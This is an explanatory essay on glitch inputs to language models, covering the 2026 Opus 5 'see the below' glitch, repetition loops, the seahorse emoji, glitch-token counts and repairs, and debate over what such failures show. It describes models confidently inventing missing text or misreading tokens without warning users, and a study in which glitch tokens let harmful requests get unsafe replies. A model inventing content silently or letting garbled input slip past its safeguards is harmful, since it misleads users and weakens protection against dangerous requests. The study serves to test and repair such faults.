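Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026. Users on X began posting strange replies from the model three days later, according to the timeline in Nicholls's *What Claude Saw Below* (2026). One version of the prompt that triggered them, which spread widely on 29 July, was "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else.

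When a prompt referred to text it didn't include, Opus 5 often made up the missing text, though it sometimes gave the sensible reply and pointed out that the text was missing. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reported that "see the math proof below" produced a proof and "see the story below" produced a story.

According to Hruss, the prompt made Opus 5 act like a base model, which is a language model trained only to continue text. Further training teaches the model to treat the user's message as a request and answer it. After an unfinished message, Opus 5 seemed to continue writing the user's part. The words "see the below" are all common, so under-trained tokens can't be the cause.

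Hruss at first suspected that Claude was revealing other people's prompts. Nicholls, who generated several hundred of the replies, considers a leak very unlikely. The invented users' messages contained phrases common in Claude's writing, and many replies drew on details Claude had saved from Nicholls's earlier conversations. One reply was an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father. Others were distressing, including a scene in which Nicholls narrated an overdose.

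Users who tried to reproduce the glitch had mixed results. One person who replied to Hruss couldn't trigger it until someone suggested a different kind of dash, and then saw it about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API, the interface developers use to connect their software to the model.

The most systematic test came from the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026). The blogger had Claude Opus 5 itself run 1,369 calls and draft the analysis, and had an OpenAI model check the statistics. Some of the calls sent Opus 5 a few characters with nothing before or after them:

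| Entire message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 |
| "---" | 1,326 |
| "--" | 96 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The long replies were invented documents, such as short stories and technical specifications. In Markdown, a plain-text formatting system, "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a horizontal line, while "--" has no special meaning. The blogger concluded that Opus 5 treated the Markdown symbols as the start of a document and generated the rest. The averages come from only a few calls per string, and reply length varied widely, from 17 to 4,867 tokens across ten identical messages of "---".

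A short instruction to the model could prevent the failure. With no instructions from the developer, "---" led to an invented document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls to Anthropic's API. When the blogger added a line explaining that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, Claude invented no documents in 24 calls. When the line was "You are a helpful assistant" instead, Opus 5 still wrote documents in 9 of 12 calls with its reasoning switched off.

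This may be the easiest 2026 case to trigger by accident. People often type "see below" and a row of dashes before pasting in a document, and some will press "send" too early. But the message then contains no question, so it is hard to say what answer the model got wrong.

The glitch seems to have faded quickly. Nicholls couldn't trigger it reliably on Opus 5 after 2 August, although it still worked on the older Opus 4.8. Some users concluded that Anthropic had patched the website. Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote, so it isn't clear whether the company fixed the glitch deliberately.

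The tests on the blog also uncovered a harmless string that made the product refuse. When the blogger sent the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", the API ended all 12 calls with a refusal and showed no text. The number, the type of log and the profession all seemed to matter:

| Unfinished title | Refusals in 12 calls |
|---|---|
| "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" | 12 |
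| "# Maintenance Log 447:" | 4 |
| "# Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of" | 1 |
| "# Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of" | 0 |
| "# Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of" | 0 |

Nobody has explained this pattern. In some of the refused calls, the API's usage figures showed that Opus 5 had already written 45 to 70 tokens, so a separate safety check may have blocked the reply partway through. A user is very unlikely to type this exact title, but developers might still encounter the same fault in other forms. Of the 720 calls to Anthropic's API, 10.7% ended in a refusal, and nearly all of these refusals came after an unfinished document.

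### Loops that start without a strange input

Chatbots sometimes repeat one token over and over during ordinary work. A user of Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the word "are" had appeared about a thousand times in the model's reasoning, in a post titled *"are" you chewing my tokens?* on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. The software version in the report dates from April 2026. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue they had previously seen with DeepSeek and OpenAI's Codex.

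Users have reported similar problems with other recent models. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a user says the Chinese model repeated an exclamation mark until it used up its limit of 256,000 tokens. In the thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a developer says Gemini 3 Flash often repeated "end." endlessly. The developer traced the problem to a rule that forced the model to answer in a fixed data format, and found a workaround.

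DeepSeek V3.1 had a related fault in 2025. It inserted the Chinese character "极" ("extreme") into text where it didn't belong. According to besthub.dev's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the 'Extreme' Token*, the bug appeared on several companies' services, including DeepSeek's own, and DeepSeek planned to fix it in a later release.

None of these failures requires special input, so ordinary users can encounter them, and they aren't failures on glitch inputs. The user who reported the "are" loop didn't know how to reproduce it and suggested only "plan something?" The GPT-6 report may well describe another such failure, so it is weak evidence that GPT-6 has glitch tokens.

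Some people have claimed that particular inputs cause loops or crashes. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* covered users who asked ChatGPT to repeat a single letter many times. The reporter tried several letters and a Japanese character, and ChatGPT worked normally each time. OpenAI might already have fixed the fault, or the fault might always have been rare.

### Plain English that leads a model astray

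In September 2025, users found that ChatGPT could malfunction when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. It would say that the emoji existed, print a different one, say that it was wrong and try again, sometimes for many lines. There is no seahorse emoji, and duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) notes that a formal proposal for one failed in 2018. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the craze to a post on X on 6 September.

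The duncan.dev post reports a first-hand test in which GPT-5 behaved this way when asked about the seahorse emoji. In *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and even mentioned a blog post explaining the phenomenon.

That explanation, by Theia Vogel, has two parts. First, the models treat the emoji as real. Many people also believe it exists, which is a reasonable guess given how many other sea animals have one. Second, the models have no way to output a seahorse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an account in which the model's internal state combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token in the vocabulary matches that combination, so the model writes the closest one available, perhaps a tropical fish or a horse. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can detect the error, but its next attempt fails in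 the same way.

The seahorse question is not a glitch input by the definition used here, although the replies look just as strange. Anyone could ask it by accident, and a teenager could look up the answer. The model also processes the question correctly, which it doesn't do with a glitch token. The error comes from a false assumption about the world, which rewording the question wouldn't remove.

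Irrelevant sentences can also cause errors. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduced CatAttack, an automatic method for finding sentences that make models fail at maths. One model generates an addition to a maths problem that leaves the correct answer unchanged. DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap model, tries to solve the altered problem, and a third model checks whether its answer is wrong. The researchers then added the successful sentences to other problems and tested stronger reasoning models on them, including DeepSeek R1.

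One of the sentences, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer when added to a problem. Across the whole set of additions, the chance rose by more than 300%. This is a relative increase. If a model normally gets 2% of problems wrong, a 300% rise brings the figure to 8%, well short of the forecast's requirement that the model fail more than half the time.

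Users sometimes include irrelevant remarks in a maths question, so they could trigger this effect by accident. The effect would probably be weaker, because the researchers selected sentences known to cause errors.

### What happens to a glitch after someone reports it

Particular strings often stop working within weeks or months. The unfinished message largely stopped working on Opus 5 within about a week of the first posts, and most of the original GPT-3 glitch tokens became harmless in later models because OpenAI changed its tokenizer. Other glitches last as long as the vocabulary that contains them. The Chinese spam tokens, for example, persisted from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

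Developers can repair glitch tokens without replacing the vocabulary, but it is difficult. The obvious method is to delete the merge that creates the bad token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, they fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but damaged so many normal ones that the total number of failures rose. For example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked before.

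Their own method doesn't change the tokenizer. It searches in advance for a better way to split each glitch token, then swaps in the new pieces whenever that token appears in a user's message, leaving the text unchanged. On average, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens in the ten models and reduced the share of failing tokens from 14.9% to 2.3%, without harming any normal token in the tests. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no alternative split, so the method couldn't repair them.

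The list of replacements works only for the model it was made for, so developers have to build a new one whenever they change the tokenizer or train the model further. Building a list took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight graphics processors for the models in the study.

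## How often do glitch inputs occur in ordinary use, and how much do they move a score?

Glitch tokens seem to have almost no effect on average scores. When Tang and colleagues repaired most of the glitch tokens in ten models, their average score on four standard benchmarks rose by less than 0.01 percentage points. But a tester who used only glitch inputs could truthfully report a very low score for the same models.

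It is easy to confuse three quantities here: the share of a vocabulary that misbehaves, the share of prompts that contain such a token, and the drop in success when a prompt does contain one. Only the last two affect the average-case score, because a bad token does no harm until someone sends it. Let *p* be the share of prompts with a glitch token, *a* the success rate on all other prompts, and *b* the success rate on prompts with one. The average-case score is then

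$$S = (1-p)\,a + p\,b = a - p\,(a-b).$$

In an invented example, 0.1% of prompts contain a glitch token, and a model's success rate on those prompts falls from 90% to 30%. Its average-case score falls by 0.1% of 60 points, or 0.06 points, to 89.94%. A tester who picks only the prompts with glitch tokens would correctly report 30% for the same model. About 1.7% of prompts would have to contain a glitch token for the average to fall by a whole point.

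### The first large count

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how common these tokens are. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. The seven models use three tokenizers, with 182,517 tokens in total. The researchers asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and give its length, three tasks that Tang and colleagues later adopted. They ran every test five times at temperature 0.

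They found 7,895 glitch tokens, 4.3% of the total. They describe counting a token as a glitch if a model failed any of the three tasks, but in summarizing the results they attribute the count to the repetition task alone, so it isn't clear which tasks the 7,895 figure covers.

Three of the researchers sorted the tokens into five types by hand. The mix varied a great deal between models:

| Type of token | Example | Share of GPT-4's glitch tokens | Share of Llama 2 7B's glitch tokens |
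|---|---|---|---|
| Common words run together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that don't form a word | "davidjl" | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Symbols only | "]!=" | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | "\GeneratedValue" | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Text with characters outside the basic English set | "réalis" | 8.4% | 45.6% |

The wrong replies fell into five types: misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it wrote random characters 72% of the time.

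Some of the listed failures hardly seem like glitches. Llama 2 13B repeated "wurden", a common German verb form, as "werden". GPT-3.5 Turbo misspelled "hierarchy", and GPT-4 declined to repeat an insult. A model that misspells "hierarchy" can still understand a question about hierarchies.

### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens, about 40 times as many, in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version with a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the difference arises because Land and Bartolo used a much stricter definition.

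Tang and colleagues also published the counts for narrower definitions:

| A token counts if the model fails to... | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repeat it | 11,733 (9.15%) | 16,884 (6.80%) |
| repeat it or spell it | 16,579 (12.93%) | 23,706 (9.55%) |
| repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

The spelling and length tests nearly double the figure for Llama, partly because they test knowledge that a model rarely needs. A model can learn what a word means and how to use it without learning how to spell it.

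The other reason is that each extra test gives the model another chance to fail. Suppose a model passes each test on 95% of ordinary tokens, and its errors on the three tests are independent. It will pass all three on only 0.95³, or about 86%, of those tokens. The remaining 14% will be wrongly counted as glitch tokens.

Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures mostly reflect problems with particular tokens, since every model counted correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary. This is weak evidence, because a model that was mediocre at counting would also get most short strings right and some longer ones wrong. Tokens that failed only the length test make up a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's total and a fifth of Qwen3.8-27B's.

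### How many prompts contain a glitch token

Li and colleagues searched for their glitch tokens in three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. One was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and the other two were collections of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. On average across the seven models, glitch tokens made up 3.4% of the tokens in Alpaca and just over 2% in each set of conversations. For GPT-4, the figures ranged from 1.3% to 2.6%.

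These are shares of tokens, and a prompt contains many tokens. If 2% of all tokens were glitch tokens, scattered at random, the share of 50-token prompts with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

The true share is probably lower, because glitch tokens tend to cluster in passages of code or foreign text. Even so, if these tokens usually spoiled the answer, GPT-4 would have failed a large part of the ordinary requests it received, and it didn't. Many of the occurrences are probably common symbols and words that the model could use well but couldn't copy, spell or measure without a mistake.

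Tang and colleagues gave ten models a total of 31,640 questions from four benchmarks, and 595 of these (1.9%) contained a glitch token for the model being tested. The table's success rates on all questions are calculated from the paper's counts. The last column covers the 489 cases in which the team had a replacement for the glitch token.

| Benchmark | Questions with a glitch token | Success on all questions | Success on questions with a glitch token |
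|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.6% | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 81.3% | 75.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 7.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% |

The models did worse on questions with glitch tokens on two benchmarks and better on the other two. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokens, since the questions that contain them may be easier or harder for other reasons. The GSM8K figure also comes from only 49 cases.

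A fairer comparison uses the same questions with and without the glitch tokens. When Tang and colleagues swapped in their replacements, the result changed in 7 of the 489 cases. Five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong, so success on these questions rose from 66.1% to 66.7%. In the formula above, *p* was about 1.5% and the drop was 0.6 points, so the glitch tokens lowered the average score by about 0.01 points.

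The repair was imperfect, so glitch inputs may lower the score slightly more than measured. Benchmark questions are also tidier than what people type. Users paste in error logs, product codes and half-finished programs, any of which could contain a rare token. Neither team measured the share of real users' prompts that contain one, so the 1.9% is only a rough guide.

### How much a glitch token lowers success

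A glitch token does little harm when the answer doesn't depend on it. To test three of the models, Tang and colleagues had another model write sentences that each contained a glitch token, along with questions about the ordinary words nearby. The three models answered 89% of these questions correctly with the glitch token left in place.

The results were much worse when the task did depend on the token. Across five models, the average success rate was 45%:

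| Task | Success with the glitch token | Success after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Answer a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Complete code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The repair raised the average by about 23 points, well short of the 60 in the invented example. That gain is a reasonable minimum for how much the tokens lower scores in such tasks, because the repair left some tokens broken.

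For a college class, a student used GPT-2 small, a very weak model by current standards, to test whether glitch tokens do more damage in complex tasks, where more can go wrong. In the simple task, the model saw a random sequence of tokens several times and had to continue the pattern. In the more complex task, it had to follow a written instruction to repeat a string.

The experiment gives no good reason to think that glitch tokens matter more in harder tasks, though its first results seemed to support that claim. In those results, accuracy on the simple task was 90% with glitch tokens and 91% with ordinary ones, while on the complex task it was 16% and 34%. The student later found that the code for the simple task had used ordinary tokens where it should have used glitch tokens. In a rerun, the relative fall in performance was similar for both kinds of token, and the student withdrew the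 claim.

### Whose prompts are affected

Some users encounter glitch tokens more often than others. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) examined three models for writing code. They ranked each model's tokens with Land and Bartolo's software and classified the most suspicious 2%.

| Kind of token | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
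| Words or characters in non-Latin scripts | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Names of variables and functions, or parts of them | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Everything else | 2.9% | 27.7% | 41.2% |

Chizhov and colleagues link the difference to vocabulary size. Qwen2.5 Coder and CodeGemma have vocabularies large enough to include words from many languages, and many of those words rarely appear in training. StarCoder2 has only 49,000 tokens, and many of its suspicious ones come from names in particular programs. These figures are for suspected tokens, since the team did not prompt the three models to confirm that each one caused errors.

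The researchers also trained their own tokenizer and traced some of its under-trained tokens to single projects. One project, FHIR, was the source of several such tokens, including its own name and fragments of longer names. Almost nobody would see those tokens except programmers working on that project, who would see them all day. Glitch tokens were also about twelve times as common in HumanEval's programming tasks as in GSM8K's maths problems, which suggests that programmers encounter them more often than other users.

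An average over all users doesn't show whether glitch failures are concentrated among a few of them. Suppose, in the invented example, that the 0.1% of prompts with glitch tokens all come from 1% of users, who send as many prompts as anyone else. One in ten of their prompts then contains a glitch token, and their success rate falls from 90% to 84%, but the overall average falls by only 0.06 percentage points. Glitch failures could therefore be unrepresentative of ordinary use as a whole and still be a regular nuisance for some people.

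The effect on speakers of languages with non-Latin scripts is harder to estimate. A language can have many under-trained tokens that its speakers seldom use, like the Chinese gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Someone would have to count glitch tokens in real prompts in each language to measure the effect.

### What a test made of failures can measure

Selecting test inputs adversarially can turn rare failures into a very low score. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) explains why such a score is weak evidence of a system's ability. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make AI systems sound less capable than they are.

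Bowman argues that if a model makes any errors at all, a test writer can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. A model that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore get the same score as one that is right half the time. Models similar to the one targeted will also do badly, however able they are, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The same procedure could give a human expert a score of zero. Many language questions require judgements on which careful readers disagree, so a tester could collect only the cases where that expert differed from the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He treats using these tests to compare models as a largely separate issue.

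A critic doesn't need a very long search to find failures. Suppose a model consistently fails one in every thousand easy questions. A critic who tries 10,000 easy questions at random should find about ten failures, and has a 99.7% chance of finding at least the three that Alexander's forecast requires. Three examples would satisfy the forecast, but they wouldn't show how many questions the model got right during the search.

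Readers can easily miss how a test was built. Bowman found papers that cited results on adversarially collected questions as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen. In 2017, researchers added misleading text to the passages in a reading test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but Bowman found that later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems.

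Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He accepts that hype is a real problem and isn't asking researchers to go easy on AI companies, but he argues that people who underrate AI systems will be badly prepared for their effects.

Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent current benchmark, also selects questions that models fail. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question got through if the models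 did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check and went to human reviewers.

The early scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step. The organisers say that this was partly by design. The 8% understates the share of expert-level questions o1 could answer, since more than four in five attempts did not get past the models, presumably in most cases because a model answered correctly. The scores were above zero partly because a model can miss a question once and guess it correctly the next time, so the organisers warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

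Larger changes are more informative, because the questions stay the same and the organisers did not choose them to defeat later models. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Human experts score about 90% in their own fields. The rise is good evidence of progress, although developers of later models could see the public questions. The organisers keep a private set to check whether models have just learned the answers. They say a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not an ability to do independent research.

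Humanity's Last Exam is hard for people too, so it is a poor guide to whether Marcus will find easy questions that chatbots get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 simple prompts, some with pictures, is a closer match. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The researchers looked for questions that were easy to explain and solve, and that they would be surprised to see a leading model fail.

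The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. The researchers chose prompts partly for their shock value, so even the higher figures don't measure success on everyday requests. But they show that the best models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions that contain no strange strings. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A critic in 2026 might therefore find it easier to make a model fail with pictures than with glitch tokens, provided that the same picture causes a wrong answer more than half the time.

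## What does a glitch failure show about a model's ability?

A glitch failure is usually weak evidence that a model lacks the ability the tester wanted to measure. When Tang and colleagues gave ten models the same text split into different tokens, about 85% of the glitch tokens stopped causing errors, though the models had not changed. But the failure may reveal a different weakness, because a model that can't read a word often invents an answer instead of reporting the problem.

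### The argument for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion can set out their argument in three steps:

1. A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test gave the model the task.
2. A glitch token does not give the model the task, because its embedding holds almost no information about the text it stands for.
3. So a failure on a glitch token is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

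If a glitch input prevents a model from reading a question correctly, its failure doesn't show whether it could have answered the question, just as a teacher can't judge the spelling of a pupil who can't hear the words.

Probability makes the first premise more exact. A failure counts against an ability only if a model without the ability is more likely to fail than a model with it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is unable to do something, once it has failed, is

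$$P(\text{unable}\mid \text{fail})=\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid \text{unable})\,P(\text{unable})}{P(\text{fail}\mid \text{unable})\,P(\text{unable})+P(\text{fail}\mid \text{able})\,P(\text{able})}.$$

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can't copy short strings. On an ordinary string, a model without the ability fails 90% of the time and a model with it fails 1% of the time, so a single failure raises the tester's estimate from 5% to 83%. On a glitch token, a model without the ability might fail 99% of the time and a model with it 95%, so the same failure raises the estimate to just 5.2%. Calling a glitch failure "no evidence" is therefore only slightly too strong.

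The second premise is easier to attack. It fits a token that the model never saw in training, but ChatGPT must have received some information about "bsite" to turn it into "website". It also fits poorly with the incomplete tokens that Jang and colleagues studied, since the models had seen each one often. Researchers have to test whether a token blocks the task.

### Performance and competence

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance), using terms the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the mistake is a failure of performance. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence to do so.

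The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. To avoid relying on hand control, researchers used puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they had expected those objects to fall.

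Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines should take the same care, and gives an example of an unfair comparison. Some image-recognition programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would describe the same pattern as something like grey and white bars on a swirling background, but the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked people to choose between the program's label and others picked at random from its list. People chose the program's label more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference came from the answer format.

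Firestone's example of a fair comparison is a puzzle that asks whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on such puzzles, and all nine did little or no better than chance. The comparison is fair because people and networks had the same two possible answers, and the limits of human eyesight could hardly have given people an advantage. In one version, people learned the rule from six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks, which date from 2018, lacked the ability itself.

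By this standard, comparing a teenager with a chatbot on " SolidGoldMagikarp" is unfair, because the teenager sees 17 letters while the chatbot receives the number of a single token. The teenager would also fail if a tester wrote the request with one symbol for each word and asked for the spelling of a word whose symbol the teenager had never seen.

Milliere and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They want researchers to compare the models' abilities fairly with those of humans. They leave aside whether developers should try to make models human-like, and Firestone leaves aside how to build such machines. The distinction therefore supports excluding glitch tokens from a test of underlying ability, but a customer can't use it to decide whether a product is good enough to use.

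### When a score reflects the wrong thing

Exam designers describe the same problem in terms of scores. They call the quality a test aims to measure its construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that quality. Score differences from any other source are construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if an exam board prints a maths paper in tiny type, pupils with poor eyesight will get lower marks than equally good mathematicians who see better.

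The glitch token "fortawesome" could distort a quiz about software in the same way. The model in Tang and colleagues' example had learned about the icon library but recognised its name only when it was written with a space. If the quiz left out the space, this model would score one mark lower than a model with the same knowledge whose tokenizer split the name differently. The lost mark would look like a gap in knowledge even though the tokenizer caused it.

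Test designers can also make the opposite mistake, construct underrepresentation, by leaving out part of what they say they are measuring. If a company advertises a score for copying any text exactly but removes the strings its model can't copy, the score no longer supports the advertisement. Designers therefore have to say what they are measuring before they decide what to exclude, because a glitch token is irrelevant to a test of software knowledge but relevant to a test of exact copying.

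### The same text in different tokens

Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch experiment directly tests the second premise. If a glitch token keeps the task from reaching the model, the model should succeed when it receives the same text in other tokens, but if the model lacks the ability, it should keep failing. The researchers left each model's weights unchanged, so the model could not learn anything between the two attempts.

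For each glitch token, a program listed ways to split exactly the same text into tokens that the model handled normally. It kept the eight splits whose tokens and neighbouring token pairs had caused errors least often. The model then had to repeat, spell and count the characters of the string in each split, and the program discarded any split that failed one of these checks. The program used twelve more questions to choose the best remaining split, which then had to be confirmed with four others. The final test also covered repeating, spelling and counting, but with wording that the program had not used to choose the split.

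The new splits repaired 225,197 of the 265,098 glitch tokens in the ten models. The repair rate ranged from 80.5% for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models to 91.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. No normal token got worse, because the method never changes how the tokenizer handles normal tokens.

A program that tries eight splits might find a working one by luck, but this seems to have been rare. In Qwen3.8-27B, 89.2% of the glitch tokens received a replacement and 87.5% passed the final test, so about 98% of the replacements also worked with the new wording. A model is also very unlikely to spell a long string correctly by guessing.

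GlitchPatch doesn't alter the model, so a model that succeeds with it must already have had the ability. Tang and colleagues also tested three methods that do alter the model, by correcting its internal signals, editing its embeddings or adding a small trained component. These repaired 25%, 58% and 71% of the glitch tokens, respectively, but they are weaker evidence of existing ability because the change itself may have supplied it.

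However, simpler ways of splitting the text worked much less well:

| How the researchers split each glitch token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the pieces that the tokenizer had joined last | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| Into single characters or bytes | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| Into the best pieces found by the search | 85% | 87.5% | 89% |

Splitting a string into single characters or bytes preserves all the information in the text, yet the models still failed on about half of the tokens. They seem to need the text in pieces that they have learned to use together. A supporter of exclusion could argue that the models had the ability, since they succeeded with some split, while an opponent could answer that an ability that depends so heavily on the split is fragile. Both are right, because in the terms used here the models had the capability but lacked robustness.

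Repeating, spelling and counting are also narrow skills. In the three more practical tasks, the models still failed about a third of the time after the repair. Some of these failures involved tokens that the method couldn't repair. Others probably came from missing knowledge, which retokenization can't supply. If a name rarely appeared in the training data, the model may have learned little about the thing it refers to. In the "fortawesome" example, the model had the knowledge, and the new split led it to describe the icon library.

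### Should a competent reader notice the problem?

Opponents of exclusion can accept all of this and still count the failure. A competent reader who finds a smudged word says it is unreadable. The rest of the request is clear, so the test can still show whether the model notices that something is missing. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and gave no sign of doubt. On this view, confident invention is itself a failure of ability, and it may matter more than a failure to copy because the user gets no warning.

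A small test in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own weaknesses. The researchers collected 15 wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting letters, rearranging words and decoding a cipher. After each one, they asked GPT-4 how difficult the question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated every question 1, the easiest. In one case it explained that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program, which is true of most programs but not of GPT-4. None of the questions involved a glitch token, and the test covered only one model from 2023.

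Glitch tokens can also affect how a model handles the rest of a request. Tang and colleagues put them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another AI model judge the replies. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. A person who couldn't read one word in a request for dangerous instructions would normally still refuse.

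But real people may not read as well as the imagined competent reader. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. People also fill in gaps without noticing. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and most people never see a hole there. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that she gave the candle to the daughter.

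ChatGPT's change from "bsite" to "website" resembles that kind of silent correction, but no human reader would change " SolidGoldMagikarp" to "distribute". The objection therefore shows that some glitch failures are evidence that the model can't recognise when part of its input is unreadable. It doesn't show that the model can't copy text or answer questions about software. A tester who cares about both abilities needs to measure them separately.

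### What failures reveal about training

A failure can also tell us something about how developers made a model, even if the model has the ability in question. McCoy and colleagues argue that one productive way to understand a language model is to start from the task its developers trained it to do. For most of training, that task is predicting the next token from the ones before it (autoregression). They compare the weaknesses that result from this training to human back pain, which biologists have linked to walking upright on a spine that evolved for life on four legs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses their work as an example of explaining a system by the problem it has to solve.

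McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task is decoding a message in which someone has moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Their reasoning again uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

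The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is in ordinary text. Only one answer fits the message exactly, so the first factor should determine the model's answer. But if the model's decoding is slightly uncertain, the second factor can change that answer.

In one test, the correct answer said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that GPT-4 gave "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, but rated "changed" 20 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so GPT-4 would choose "changed".

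The experiments supported the prediction. Each row below compares GPT-4's accuracy on two versions of a task that should be about equally hard:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message shifted by 13 letters | Likely sentence: 51% | Unlikely sentence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence: 97% | Unlikely sentence: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common rules: 42% | Rare rules: 23% |
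| Multiply two three-digit numbers | Written in digits: 46% | Written like "tWo HuNdReD": 17% |

The multiplication result is the closest to a glitch failure, because the question means the same in both versions and only its form changes.

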